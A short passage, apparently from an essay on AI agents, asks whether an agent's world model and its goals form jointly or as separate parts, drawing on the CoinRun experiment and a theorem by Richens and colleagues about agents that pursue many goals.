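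For artificial networks, one could train an agent for one goal and then check whether it has learned distinctions that matter only for another. If it has, and can learn the new goal without much change to its model of the world, that would suggest separate parts. Having to change that model first would suggest joint formation. CoinRun hints at joint formation, because the critic's estimates hardly responded to a coin that had always appeared at the end of the level. But the critic only had to predict one kind of reward. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that can pursue a wide range of far-reaching goals, and such agents can't leave out information just because one goal doesn't require it. Joint formation is therefore more plausible for narrowly trained agents than for agents that constantly have to take on new goals.
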